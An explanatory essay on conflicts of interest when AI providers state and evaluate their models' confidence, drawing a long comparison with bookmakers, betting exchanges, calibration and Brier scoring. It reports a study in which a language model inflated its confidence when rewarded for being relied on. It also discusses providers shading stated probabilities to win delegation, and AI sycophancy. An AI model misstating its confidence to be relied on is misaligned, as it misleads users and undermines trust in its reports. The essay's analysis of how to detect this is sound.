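# Conflicts of interest when an AI provider both supplies and evaluates predictions

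## What a conflict of interest over probabilities is, and how it could be detected

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems attach a confidence level to their answers, as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certainly". The provider, the firm that runs the model and offers access to it, usually decides how that confidence appears. It also publishes figures on the model's accuracy and earns money when people rely on the answers. A provider in this position has a conflict of interest over probabilities. Bookmakers are in a similar position because they set the odds on an event and take the other side of every bet.

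A software engineer can write a feature herself or hand it to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own. The agent reports a 90% chance of success, so she hands the job over. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this choice mathematically. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a working feature is worth 100 dollars to her, writing it herself costs 30 dollars of effort and never fails, and the agent charges 10 dollars whether or not it succeeds. Doing the work herself leaves her with 70 dollars. If the 90% is right, handing it over leaves her with 80 on average. If the true chance is 70%, handing it over leaves her with 60 on average, which is less than if she had written the feature herself, but the provider still collects its 10 dollars.

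She breaks even when the agent's true chance of success is 80%. If the chance is lower, the provider loses a sale by reporting it honestly. She would also struggle to detect a dishonest estimate, because she can find out whether the agent could do a task only by delegating it to the agent.

### Four roles in one firm

In that sale, the provider ran the model, chose how to show its confidence, measured its accuracy and took the fee.

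There is more than one way to show a language model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list three places to look for it: the probabilities the model computes internally for each piece of text, the figure it states when asked, and its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. These can differ. A model may have good internal probabilities but state poor ones, and users see only the text.

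Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through the reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer models have since overtaken both). They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. The omission would suit a provider with something to hide, but it also fits their explanation, which is habit. Academic papers on language models mostly leave out calibration too, and researchers aren't paid according to how much users trust a model. Even a large set of benchmark scores would leave a gap, because, as Cheng and Reshidi (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, a user can learn very little about a model's reliability on her taxes from a high advertised score in mathematics.

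Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns more as customers deploy more agents and use more tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on each task, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

Other forecasters usually hold only some of these roles. A national weather service makes, words and scores its own forecasts, but it does not sell products that people buy because of them. A bookmaker sets the odds and profits from the bets, but the results are public, so anyone who saved the odds can score them. Outsiders can and do test AI models on public questions, but the provider may be the only party with anything close to a full record of the forecasts its models make on paying users' private questions.

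*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies chapter on medicine, gives the standard definition of a conflict of interest: "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anybody. Here the primary interest is an accurate probability and the secondary interest is the fee. The existence of this conflict doesn't show that any provider has distorted a probability. Testing whether the fee affects the probabilities requires a way to score them.

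### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a tester has the agent attempt ten of the engineer's tasks, and it succeeds at seven. The table compares three ways the agent might have reported its confidence beforehand. The last two columns apply the prices above to an engineer who believes the report and delegates a task only when the reported confidence exceeds 80%.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Successes | Brier score | Engineer's net value | Provider's fees |
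|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.21 | 700 | 0 |
| Inflated | 90% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.25 | 600 | 100 |
| Selective | 100% on five, 40% on five | 5 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0.12 | 800 | 50 |

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tasks it puts at 70% succeed. The flat agent and the selective agent are both calibrated. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain the value of calibration with the example of a traveller who hears a rain forecast in a strange city. If she knows the forecast is calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the local forecaster's habits. The engineer can apply her 80% threshold to predictions she knows are calibrated in the same way.

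The inflated agent is overconfident by 20 points. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy found that researchers had used that word for three things: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are precise. For an AI system, the useful meaning is only that stated confidence exceeds actual accuracy, whatever the cause.

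Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The flat agent's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the engineer choose which tasks to delegate because they lack sharpness, the extent to which forecasts move away from the average rate towards 0% or 100%. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Its rule for comparing forecasters is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". The selective agent easily wins by that rule, and it also leaves the engineer best off.

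The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and a lower score is better. For the inflated agent, each success adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81, so seven successes and three failures add up to 2.5, or 0.25 per task. If an event happens with frequency p and the forecaster quotes q every time, the score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is the penalty for quoting the wrong probability. It is 0.04 for the inflated agent's 20-point exaggeration but only 0.0025 for a 5-point one, so mild inflation worsens the score very little.

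Since that term vanishes only when q equals p, a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting the true belief. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score at the US Weather Bureau because other systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant announcing something other than what they expected. In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. The forecasts scored 0.095, against 0.21 for saying 30% every time. (Brier added the rain and no-rain columns together, so the printed figures are twice these.)

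A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster who wants a good score a reason to report honest probabilities. The provider in the table also wants fees. Better information earns it more, with 50 dollars from the selective agent and nothing from the flat one, but inflation earns it 100 dollars. In a longer relationship, the engineer would notice the failures and might leave, which limits how much a provider can inflate.

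She would need to check many more than ten tasks, though, because an agent whose stated 90% is accurate will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time. Foster and Hart cite a far larger sample from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had given a 10% chance to 107,962 separate predictions, of which 9% came true.

### Three causes of a wrong probability

Say the record is long enough, and the agent's 90% really does mean 70%. There are still three explanations to choose between.

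An agent's predictions may err in the same direction for years because of ignorance rather than a conflict of interest. Company analysts are known for "walk-downs", in which early forecasts are too optimistic and fall as the date approaches. The usual explanation is that analysts want to please the managers they cover. But *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* (Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng, 2018) found the same pattern in forecasts of US economic growth by forecasters affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, who have strong reasons to be accurate and no managers to please. Downturns are harder to forecast than upturns, which the paper argues is enough to produce the pattern.

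The error may also be a side effect of training, with no commercial motive behind it. After their first stage of training, language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the later stages, in which developers tune them to follow instructions and please human raters, tend to make their calibration worse. One mechanism, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) credits to Leng and colleagues, involves the reward model, the program that grades answers during training. Reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which teaches the language model to express confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that overconfidence also gets worse under reinforcement learning in which a computer, rather than a human rater, checks the answers, such as solutions in mathematics. *Balancing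 Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of training the same base models. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while fine-tuning on worked examples gave much better calibration, so the difference came from the training method.

The remaining explanation is shading, which means moving a quoted probability away from one's best estimate because one benefits from the change. An AI provider can do this by choosing, during training, a general policy for how the model reports its findings. It need not decide answer by answer, and Cheng and Reshidi observe that no firm could deliberate over every question its users send.

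That makes it hard for outsiders to tell shading from a side effect. Suppose a training method happens to inflate confidence by 20 points, and the provider knows this and could correct it but doesn't, because confident agents sell. It seems fair to count that as shading by neglect. But nobody outside the firm can know the provider's motive, and the National Academies advise against trying to infer it, because motives usually can't be inferred reliably and those of institutions are more opaque than those of individuals.

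### A test for shading

If a seller's financial stake is influencing its probabilities, the errors should favour the seller, grow with the stake, and shrink when the stake is removed. Miscalibration alone does not establish that influence, because ignorance and training can each cause plenty of it.

The direction of error that would benefit the provider has to be specified before anyone looks at the data, because almost any error can be made to look profitable afterwards. For the coding agent that direction is upwards, but in other settings it is less obvious. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company that wants its product to look reliable pushes answers away from the user's existing beliefs if she checks every answer equally often. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best by pulling some of them towards her beliefs.

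Errors in economic forecasts can vary with what the forecaster's employer stands to gain. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied twenty years of published forecasts of US output. They theorized that some employers gain more from the publicity of a bold forecast than from an accurate one, and that forecasters at such firms should stray furthest from the consensus. The differences between industries were consistent with this theory.

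Removing the forecaster's stake, when possible, is the most informative part of the test. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that private forecasters respond too strongly to their own information and too weakly to public information, as one would expect of people trying to stand out. They found no sign of either bias in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay unpublished for five years. Federal Reserve staff differ from private forecasters in more than their incentives, so incentives may not explain the whole difference. Still, this kind of comparison doesn't always indicate a conflict of interest, and it gave no evidence of one in the growth forecasts that Patatoukas and colleagues studied.

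Arghal and colleagues held more fixed by testing the same language model in two settings. When asked directly for its confidence on multiple-choice mathematics problems, the model gave an average of 82.2% but got 72.6% right, a gap of 9.6 points. In a game that rewarded it whenever the user delegated, the gap was 19.2 points. Someone who saw only the larger figure might have attributed the whole gap to the reward, although a gap half that size appeared without one.

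Nobody can buy the same commercial assistant from a provider with no stake in its use, but a change in pricing might allow a similar comparison. Under a flat subscription, an extra task uses the provider's computing power and brings in no fee, while under per-token billing it brings in revenue. If a provider switched from a flat subscription to per-token billing without changing the model, and stated confidence then rose with no gain in accuracy, shading would be hard to rule out.

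### Why betting is a useful comparison

Betting already offers researchers this kind of variation. It has many events with clear outcomes, usually known within hours, and sellers with and without a stake in the result. A bookmaker wins what the bettor loses and may gain by quoting a wrong probability. A betting exchange charges a fee to bettors who trade with each other, so it has no direct interest in which side wins. The comparison with AI providers is limited because a bookmaker's odds are an offer to pay, and a well-informed bettor can profit from careless odds, whereas a provider whose agent reports 90% has usually not promised anything.

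Betting odds need adjusting before they can be treated as forecasts, because they include the bookmaker's margin. Decimal odds give the total return on a stake of one unit, including the stake, and their reciprocal is the implied probability. In a tennis match with odds of 1.80 on one player and 2.00 on the other, the implied probabilities are 1/1.80 = 55.6% and 1/2.00 = 50%, which add up to 105.6%. The excess of 5.6 points, called the overround, is the bookmaker's margin. A bettor who staked 55.56 on the first player and 50 on the second would pay 105.56 and get back 100 whoever won. If someone compared the raw figures with results, this margin would look like overconfidence about both players.

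The usual remedy is to divide each figure by the total, which gives 52.6% and 47.4%. Another is to take an equal number of percentage points off each side. The choice hardly matters for an even match, but it matters more when one side is a strong favourite. With odds of 1.10 on the favourite and 8.00 on the outsider, the first method gives the outsider 12.1% and the second gives 10.8%. Each method assumes a particular split of the bookmaker's margin between the two sides, and that split is often what is in dispute.

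The assumption about the margin matters most for the favourite–longshot bias, the best-known irregularity in betting odds. In this pattern, bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones. If the odds are read as forecasts, they exaggerate the outsider's chances proportionally more than the favourite's. One can measure the losses directly from the odds and results of a long enough run of bets, without any assumption about the margin.

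## How bookmakers gain by quoting a wrong probability

Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, argued that bookmakers on American football predict games better than their customers do, know which teams the customers like to back, and give slightly bad terms on those teams. He argued that this is more profitable than the common picture of bookmaking, in which the firm adjusts its odds until each side attracts the same amount of money, then collects its commission whoever wins. A bookmaker who worked that way would need no opinion about the result, and so would have no reason to misstate one.

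### Levitt's model

Most bets on the National Football League (NFL) involve a point spread. If the bookmaker makes the home team a 3-point favourite, a bet on the home team wins only if the team wins by more than 3 points, which bettors call covering the spread. A bet on the visitors wins if they win or lose by less than 3. Both bets pay the same, so the spread amounts to a quoted probability of 50% for each side. A bettor usually risks $110 to win $100, and the extra $10 is the bookmaker's commission, which only losing bettors pay.

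Let p be the favourite's chance of covering the spread, f the share of the money on the favourite, and v the commission. The bookmaker wins the favourite's share of the money when the favourite fails to cover and the underdog's share when it covers. On average that comes to (1 − p)f + p(1 − f), or f + p − 2pf. The bookmaker collects 1 + v for each unit it wins and pays out 1 for each unit it loses, so its expected profit per unit bet is

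(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1.

Suppose the commission is 0.10 and the public puts 60% of its money on the favourite. With a fair spread, the favourite covers 50% of the time, and the bookmaker wins half the money and makes a profit of 5.0%. If the bookmaker sets the spread a little too high, so that the favourite covers only 47% of the time, it wins 50.6% of the money. This 3-point error in the probability raises its profit by a quarter, to 6.3%.

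The formula can be rearranged to give an expected profit of v/2 + 2(2 + v)(f − ½)(½ − p). The first term, v/2, is what a balanced book earns. The second is the gain from shading, which depends on how lopsided the betting is, multiplied by the size of the error. If the public splits evenly at a fair spread, shading gains nothing. The public need not be mistaken for shading to pay, since, as Levitt points out, people who enjoy backing favourites may be rational to pay for it.

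Bettors limit the shading by switching sides as the terms get worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60% of the money backs the favourite at a fair spread and that each point of shading moves one percentage point of the money to the underdog. Profit then peaks at about 6.05% with 5 points of shading. At 10 points, the money is evenly split and profit is back to 5.0%, the same as at the fair spread.

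Bettors who don't share the public's taste for favourites impose a tighter limit on the bookmaker. At 110 to win 100, a bettor profits by winning more than 52.4% of bets (110/210). In the worked example the underdog covers 53% of the time, so anyone who bet on every underdog would profit. The favourite's 47% chance of covering is therefore slightly too low. A bookmaker who kept that chance at 47.6% would earn about 6.0%.

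Neither limit gives much protection to an engineer deciding whether to use a coding agent. A bookmaker who inflates a probability makes the bet more expensive and drives some bettors away, whereas a provider who quotes an inflated 90% chance of success makes its agent look better and attracts customers. Someone who doubts the 90% also has no way to bet against it.

### Contest picks and real bets

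Levitt tested the model on 19,770 picks made by 285 people in a contest that an online sportsbook ran during the 2001–02 season. Entrants paid $250 each and picked five games a week against the spread, and the most successful took 60% of the pool. In almost half the games, at least two-thirds of the picks were on one side. If entrants had picked at random, nearly two-thirds of games would have split 55–45 or closer, but only a fifth did.

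Bettors' choices were easy to predict, which makes it less likely that the bookmaker wanted a balanced book and misjudged them. Favourites attracted 60.6% of picks, and favourites playing away attracted 68.2%. A bookmaker trying to balance its book could have raised the spreads on those teams until the imbalance disappeared.

Game results support the same conclusion. Over 21 seasons and almost 4,800 games, favourites covered the spread 48.2% of the time and away favourites 46.7%. Underdogs overall fell just short of the 52.4% needed for betting on them to be profitable, while home underdogs slightly exceeded it.

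Levitt put the gain at 20–30% of the bookmaker's gross profit, but this is a projection from a model rather than a recorded profit. The model combines the entrants' preferences with the win rates for each type of team, which gives bettors an expected win rate of 49.45%. At that rate the bookmaker earns 6.16%, or 23% more than the 5.0% from a balanced book. The entrants' picks actually won 50.1% of the time, which would have earned the bookmaker about 4.8%, slightly less than a balanced book. The entrants did a little better than their taste for favourites implied, but the difference could easily be luck.

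The picks also differed from ordinary bets. Paul and Weinbach (2007), in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, object that entrants paid a single 250-dollar fee for the season, less than many bettors stake in a week, and risked nothing extra on each pick. Levitt himself mentions that a contest with most of its prize money at the top rewards unpopular picks, and that only 100 of the 285 entrants took part every week.

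Paul and Weinbach collected the share of dollars bet on each side at a real sportsbook, Sportsbook.com, for all 256 games of the 2006–07 regular season. Their regression predicts that a 7-point home favourite attracts about 61% of the money and a 7-point away favourite about 77%. When at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog covered in 66 of 103 games. Betting against the public may not be reliably profitable, since they note that backing home underdogs would have lost heavily a season earlier. They say informed bettors don't correct the spreads because sportsbooks cap the size of bets and can refuse any bet.

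In *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, Humphreys (2010) used betting shares averaged across four online sportsbooks over four seasons. In about nine games out of ten, the split was too uneven to guarantee the bookmaker a profit. He simulated the bookmaker's return, assuming that the same amount was bet on every game and that the average stake was the same on both sides. A balanced book would have returned 5.0% every season.

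| NFL season | Share of bets on favourites | Favourites that covered | Simulated return at closing spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 61.6% | 55% | 3.7% |
| 2006 | 60.3% | 42% | 7.7% |
| 2007 | 62.3% | 51% | 5.0% |
| 2008 | 61.5% | 49% | 5.5% |

The average return is about 5.5%, a tenth more than a balanced book would earn, but returns vary between seasons by much more than that gain. Favourites' results change a lot from year to year, though the crowd's preference for them hardly does. With 256 games in a season, the standard error on the covering rate is about 3 percentage points, so one season is too short to detect shading of 2 points, and Levitt needed 21 seasons to detect it.

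Other evidence also shows that bookmakers don't balance their books. In *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, Strumpf analysed records that prosecutors seized from illegal bookmakers in New York. One large operation often won or lost $100,000 in a day on $500,000 of bets. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach (2008) found that favourites in professional basketball also draw a disproportionate share of the bets, and that the share grows with the spread.

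An unbalanced book isn't evidence of shading, because a bookmaker who quotes its honest estimate, adds a margin and accepts the risk will also take more money on one side whenever the public has a preference. Whelan, in *The Balanced Book Myth*, reports that the American sportsbook DraftKings now publishes its betting splits, which are almost never balanced, and argues that it wouldn't publish them if they helped customers beat it. Distinguishing shading from honest risk-taking requires checking how often the popular side wins, and that evidence supports Levitt, but only modestly.

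### Why outsiders get the worst odds

When people bet on who will win, rather than against a spread, the odds on the two sides can differ greatly and the favourite–longshot bias can appear. Many explanations of the bias assume that bettors love risk or misjudge small probabilities. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2026) explains it without either assumption. In its account, bettors disagree with one another but are right on average, and the bookmaker charges more to those who are less sensitive to price.

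In their example, Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley, ignoring draws. Break-even decimal odds are therefore 1.25 on City and 5.00 on Burnley. An optimistic City fan who puts City's chance at 90% will accept odds as low as 1.11. A Burnley fan who also overestimates their team's chance by 10 points, putting it at 30%, will accept odds as low as 3.33. For the same payout, the City fan will stake up to an eighth more than at break-even odds, and the Burnley fan up to half more.

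An earlier version of the paper, Hegarty and Whelan's *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (2023), derives the odds that a bookmaker without competitors would choose. If beliefs about an outcome spread evenly up to σ above and below its true probability p, and the bookmaker has no running costs, its best odds are

1 / √(p(p + σ)).

This is the geometric mean of the break-even odds and the lowest odds the most optimistic bettor would accept. In the City match, with σ at 10 points, it gives 1.18 on City and 4.08 on Burnley, so bettors lose an average of 6% of their stake on City and 18% on Burnley.

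Dividing out the overround, as in the tennis example earlier, gives City 77.6% and Burnley 22.4%. Burnley, the outsider, has a real chance of 20%, so the adjusted odds still exaggerate it, even though the bookmaker knows the right figure and the bettors are right on average.

The account also makes a prediction about draws that most rival accounts don't. In an even match, home and away supporters disagree about who will win, but both think a draw slightly less likely than it is. Because they disagree little about the draw, few people will overpay for it, and bets on draws should lose about as little as bets on strong favourites. When one team is much stronger, most of the disagreement is about whether the weaker team can hold out for a draw, so draws should become a bad bet. The results matched the prediction for both kinds of match, which is hard to explain by a general love of risk.

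Hegarty and Whelan also compare two ways of betting on the same matches. The first is a bet on a home win, an away win or a draw. European retail bookmakers dominate this market. They spend heavily on marketing and restrict or ban customers who hunt for the best odds, so Hegarty and Whelan treat them as close to a monopoly even though there are many of them. The second is the Asian handicap, which deducts goals from the stronger team. With a handicap of 1.5, a bet on that team pays out only if the team wins by two or more goals. Bookmakers in this market accept professional bettors and compete on price.

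The 2026 paper covers more than 150,000 European matches and finds a strong favourite–longshot bias in home, draw and away bets but none in handicap bets. In the 2023 version, which covers 84,230 matches, home, draw and away bets in the retail market lost 9.4% on average when they had about a 26% chance of winning, and 6.1% when they had about a 48% chance. Over the same range of probabilities, the less likely handicap bets lost 3.5% and the more likely ones lost 4.1%.

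This is much better evidence than the retail bias alone, because both sets of odds concern the same matches. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the two markets attract different customers and handicaps rule out the extreme outsiders on which retail bettors lose most. The handicap bookmakers also seem less worried about risk, which could affect their odds regardless of competition.

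### Explanations without exploitation

A bookmaker may quote bad odds on outsiders to protect itself from large swings in its results. In *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, Whelan (2023) models firms that dislike such swings but compete away any excess profit.

The bookmaker's margin discourages favourite backers more than outsider backers. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of winning and the bookmaker needs 5% of stakes to cover costs and normal profit. At competitive odds, only people who put the favourite's chance above 84.2% will back it, while anyone who puts it below 78.9% will back the outsider. If beliefs are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, about 29% of potential bettors back the favourite and 44% back the outsider. The bookmaker then faces a large payout if the outsider wins. If it dislikes that risk, it will worsen the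 outsider's odds and improve the favourite's, which produces the usual bias, where outsiders are worse value than favourites. Outsider backers get a poor deal, but the bookmaker doesn't make an excess profit from them.

Shin's models, published in 1991 and 1992, describe a better-known defence. Some bettors in the models are insiders who already know the result, as a stable hand might know that a horse is unfit. The bookmaker can't identify the insiders and loses every bet it takes from them, so it lowers the odds for everybody.

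In the 1992 version, ordinary bettors back each competitor in proportion to its true chance, while insiders always back the winner. Suppose insiders have 2% of the money. When a competitor with an 80% chance wins, insiders hold about 2.5% of the winning bets, but when one with a 5% chance wins, they hold about 29%. Insiders are therefore a much bigger threat to the bookmaker on longshots, so the bookmaker shortens the odds on longshots most.

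Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, finds little support for inside information as a cause of the bias in modern sport. Unlike real bettors, those in the 1992 model ignore the odds, and the model matches the losses on extreme outsiders in football only if insiders hold at least 10% of the money. In the 1991 model, the bias comes from disagreement among ordinary bettors, and changing the number of insiders doesn't affect the ratio of the two teams' odds. When Whelan gave the ordinary bettors more realistic beliefs, the insiders' effect on the ratio was tiny. The market also collapsed easily. With insiders holding 2.5% of the money, a bookmaker could profit only on matches where the favourite's chance of winning was above 67%.

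Whelan is arguing against a rival to his own theory, but his objections to Shin's assumptions seem strong for major football leagues, where teams' form and injuries are public. They are less persuasive for horse racing, where owners and trainers may well know more than the public.

Risk aversion is harder to rule out. Hegarty and Whelan say that retail bookmakers appear to be risk-averse, while handicap bookmakers behave almost as if they were indifferent to risk. Risk aversion therefore predicts the same pattern as market power, with a bias in the retail odds and none in the handicap odds. However, *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2025) reports that even the same bookmakers price the two markets differently. This favours market power, because a single firm presumably has a single attitude to risk.

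### When popular teams get better odds

In Levitt's data, bettors on the popular side got the worse deal, but studies of European football have found the opposite. Forrest and Simmons (2008) found that bookmakers offered better terms on the more widely supported club in Spanish matches. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2011) found the same in English football, especially at weekends, when more casual supporters may be betting.

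The disagreement comes largely from the assumption in Levitt's model that the total number of bets is fixed. A bettor who dislikes the terms can switch to the other team but can't go to another bookmaker. Under that assumption, a discount for the popular team can never raise the bookmaker's profit, because it would only improve the terms for the larger group of customers, who were going to bet anyway.

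A bookmaker whose customers can leave has to consider how many it would lose by lowering its odds. In Hegarty and Whelan's model, the most profitable odds are the break-even odds multiplied by ε/(ε + 1), where ε, the elasticity, is roughly the percentage of betting money the bookmaker loses when it lowers the odds by 1%. If a 1% cut drives away 10% of the money, the bookmaker should offer 10/11, or about 91%, of the break-even odds. If the same cut drives away 20%, it should offer 20/21, or about 95%.

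The number of supporters doesn't enter this formula, so doubling a team's following at every price would double the bookmaker's profit on that bet without changing the most profitable odds. Popular teams get better odds if their supporters are more likely than other bettors to compare prices, and worse odds if their supporters are more loyal. Online bookmakers in Spain and England could attract a large group of supporters by offering better odds than their rivals. NFL bettors had less reason to shop around because, as Levitt notes, bookmakers offered nearly identical spreads.

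In Strumpf's records, some New York bettors always backed the Yankees, the local baseball team. Their illegal bookmakers knew this and gave them substantially worse odds than other clients. Such bookmakers dealt repeatedly with people they knew, often on trust, so a client couldn't easily place the same bet with a stranger.

Bookmakers may also leave the odds undistorted when bettors strongly prefer one side. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) describes a study by Flepp, Nüesch and Franck of bets at a German bookmaker on whether a football match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. About 80% of the money was on more goals, since few people enjoy hoping for a low score. Under Levitt's model, the bookmaker would offer worse odds on that side, but the two bets gave equal average returns. This was probably because customers could easily compare odds at other bookmakers.

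To predict which way a bookmaker will shade its odds, a researcher therefore needs to know both which side the public prefers and how readily those customers would switch to another firm.

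## Bookmakers and betting exchanges compared on the same events

If bookmakers' profits distort their odds, a seller that doesn't profit from the result should offer more accurate odds on the same events. Betting exchanges come close to this. Researchers who compared them with bookmakers on thousands of football matches and horse races usually found the exchange's odds more accurate. In football the difference is small, though, and the bookmaker's stake in the result is only one of several possible reasons for it.

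### How an exchange matches bets

On an exchange, customers bet against each other. Backing a team means betting that it will win, and laying it means betting that it won't. Suppose one customer offers to lay a team at odds of 3.00 and another accepts by backing it with £100. If the team wins, the backer wins £200 from the layer. Otherwise the layer wins the backer's £100. The customer who posted the offer is called the maker, and the one who accepted it is the taker.

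*Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) reproduces the screen that Betfair, a large exchange, showed a few hours before England played Serbia in November 2025. For each result, the screen listed the three best odds for backing and for laying, with the amount available at each. A customer could accept one of these offers or post a new one and wait for someone to take it.

The exchange operator takes a commission from whoever wins. At a rate of 5%, it would collect £10 in the example if the team won and £5 if it didn't. So it earns more when an outsider wins, but it can't lose money on the bet and it doesn't set the odds.

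An AI provider that charges by the task, like the one behind the engineer's coding agent, earns money much as an exchange operator does, and both want more business. The operator can't attract bets by adjusting the odds, because its customers post them. But the provider sets the probability that persuades the engineer to delegate, so charging a commission would not by itself make its probabilities trustworthy.

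### Small differences in football

In the best-known comparison, *Prediction Accuracy of Different Market Structures* (2010), Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch collected odds from eight bookmakers and Betfair on the same 5,478 football matches. Betfair's implied probabilities had slightly better Brier scores, but its odds were very closely correlated with the bookmakers'.

The difference is easiest to see in away wins, which are usually the less likely result. Away teams won 25.6% of the matches. Betfair's odds implied an average probability of 26.3%, and a randomly chosen bookmaker's odds implied 27.3%. Both were too high, and the bookmaker's error was more than twice as large.

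With 5,478 matches, luck alone would typically move the share of away wins by about 0.6 percentage points, so Betfair's excess of 0.7 points could easily be luck, while the bookmakers' excess of 1.7 points probably isn't. The one-point gap between Betfair and the bookmakers is more reliable than either figure, because both priced the same matches and a lucky season for away teams would affect them equally.

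A difference of one percentage point barely changes a Brier score. Forecasting 25.6% for every away win would score about 0.19. An average error of 1.7 points adds roughly 0.0003 to a score, and an error of 0.7 points adds 0.00005. Bettors would notice the difference more, since the fair odds are 3.80 for a 26.3% chance and 3.66 for a 27.3% chance, which pay about 4% less. The difference is still small compared with the effect reported by Arghal and colleagues, who found that rewarding a language model for being relied on added almost ten points to its overconfidence.

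Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2019) found little bias even among bookmakers. They studied the odds that 51 online bookmakers set on more than 16,000 English matches from 2010 onwards. The odds were generally unbiased, both between favourites and outsiders and between home wins, draws and away wins. The bookmakers did neglect some of the information in their competitors' odds, but this error seems unlikely to have earned them anything.

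This seems to conflict with the strong favourite–longshot bias that Hegarty and Whelan found in European retail odds. This may be partly because they measured losses, which magnify small errors in the odds on outsiders. If a team has a 5% chance and the odds imply 6%, its backers lose 17% of their stakes on average. The same one-point error on a team with a 50% chance costs its backers only 2%. A test that compares probabilities with results could easily miss a one-point error on outsiders.

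### A larger difference in horse racing

A horse race has more possible winners than a football match has results, and many are extreme outsiders, so any bias against longshots should be easier to find in racing. British bookmakers complained of unfair competition when exchanges began to take their business. In *Market Efficiency in Person‐to‐Person Betting*, Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams (2006) answered that exchanges had made betting cheaper and its odds more accurate. They compared exchange and traditional odds on the same British races and found significantly less bias on the exchanges.

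In an earlier version, Smith and colleagues made the stronger claim that the exchanges passed both weak and strong tests of market efficiency, which check whether bettors could profit from past prices and from private information, respectively. In the abstract of the published article, they claim only that the exchanges were less biased, which is the safer conclusion.

The same three economists later compared the forecasts directly in *Do bookmakers possess superior skills to bettors in predicting outcomes?* (Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams, 2009). In markets with heavy betting, exchange odds predicted the results of British races better than the matching bookmaker odds did. The economists also tried to control for spillovers between the two markets. A bookmaker can watch the exchange and copy its prices, which would make the two sellers look more alike than if each worked alone.

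The 2006 paper found that a model based on information explained the favourite–longshot bias better than bettors' taste for risk did, and it did not attribute the bias to bookmakers exploiting their customers. Shin's insider models are of this kind, and researchers often summarise their results with Shin's z, the estimated share of money bet by insiders. But Whelan (2024) argues that z can be positive when there are no insiders, and that differences in z more probably reflect bookmakers' costs or the amount of competition. If so, a lower z on an exchange wouldn't show that the exchange had fewer insiders, because its lower costs alone might explain the difference.

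### Bets that could not lose

Sometimes a bookmaker's odds are so much better than the exchange's that a bettor can profit whatever happens. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.10 on the home team, and an exchange with a 5% commission lets bettors lay the team (bet against it) at 2.00. A bettor stakes £100 on the team with the bookmaker and accepts another user's £107.69 bet on it at the exchange. If the home team wins, she gains £110 from the bookmaker and loses £107.69 on the exchange. If it doesn't, she loses £100 and gains £102.31 after commission. She makes £2.31 either way. If the exchange odds were 2.05, the commission would turn this profit into a small certain loss, so the method works only when the bookmaker's odds are clearly higher than the exchange's.

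*Inter-market Arbitrage in Betting* (Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch, 2013) found that combining bookmaker and exchange bets gave a sure profit in 19.2% of matches. A match counted if even one bookmaker's odds made this possible, so the rate for any single firm would be lower.

If the exchange price was about right, a bookmaker offering such odds gave up its whole margin on that bet and perhaps lost money. The odds were more likely a form of advertising than a mistake. A generous price on one result brings in customers who go on to make other, less favourable bets, much as a supermarket might sell milk below cost. Carelessness could explain a few cases, but one match in five is a lot for firms whose business depends on predicting football.

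In these cases the bookmaker's odds implied too low a probability, and the customer benefited. A commercial motive can therefore push a quoted probability in either direction, even at the same firm on the same afternoon. Generous odds on one team and poor odds on another partly cancel out in averages over many matches, so the distortions in individual matches may be larger than the small average gap between bookmakers and Betfair.

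### How the adjustment for the margin can create a bias

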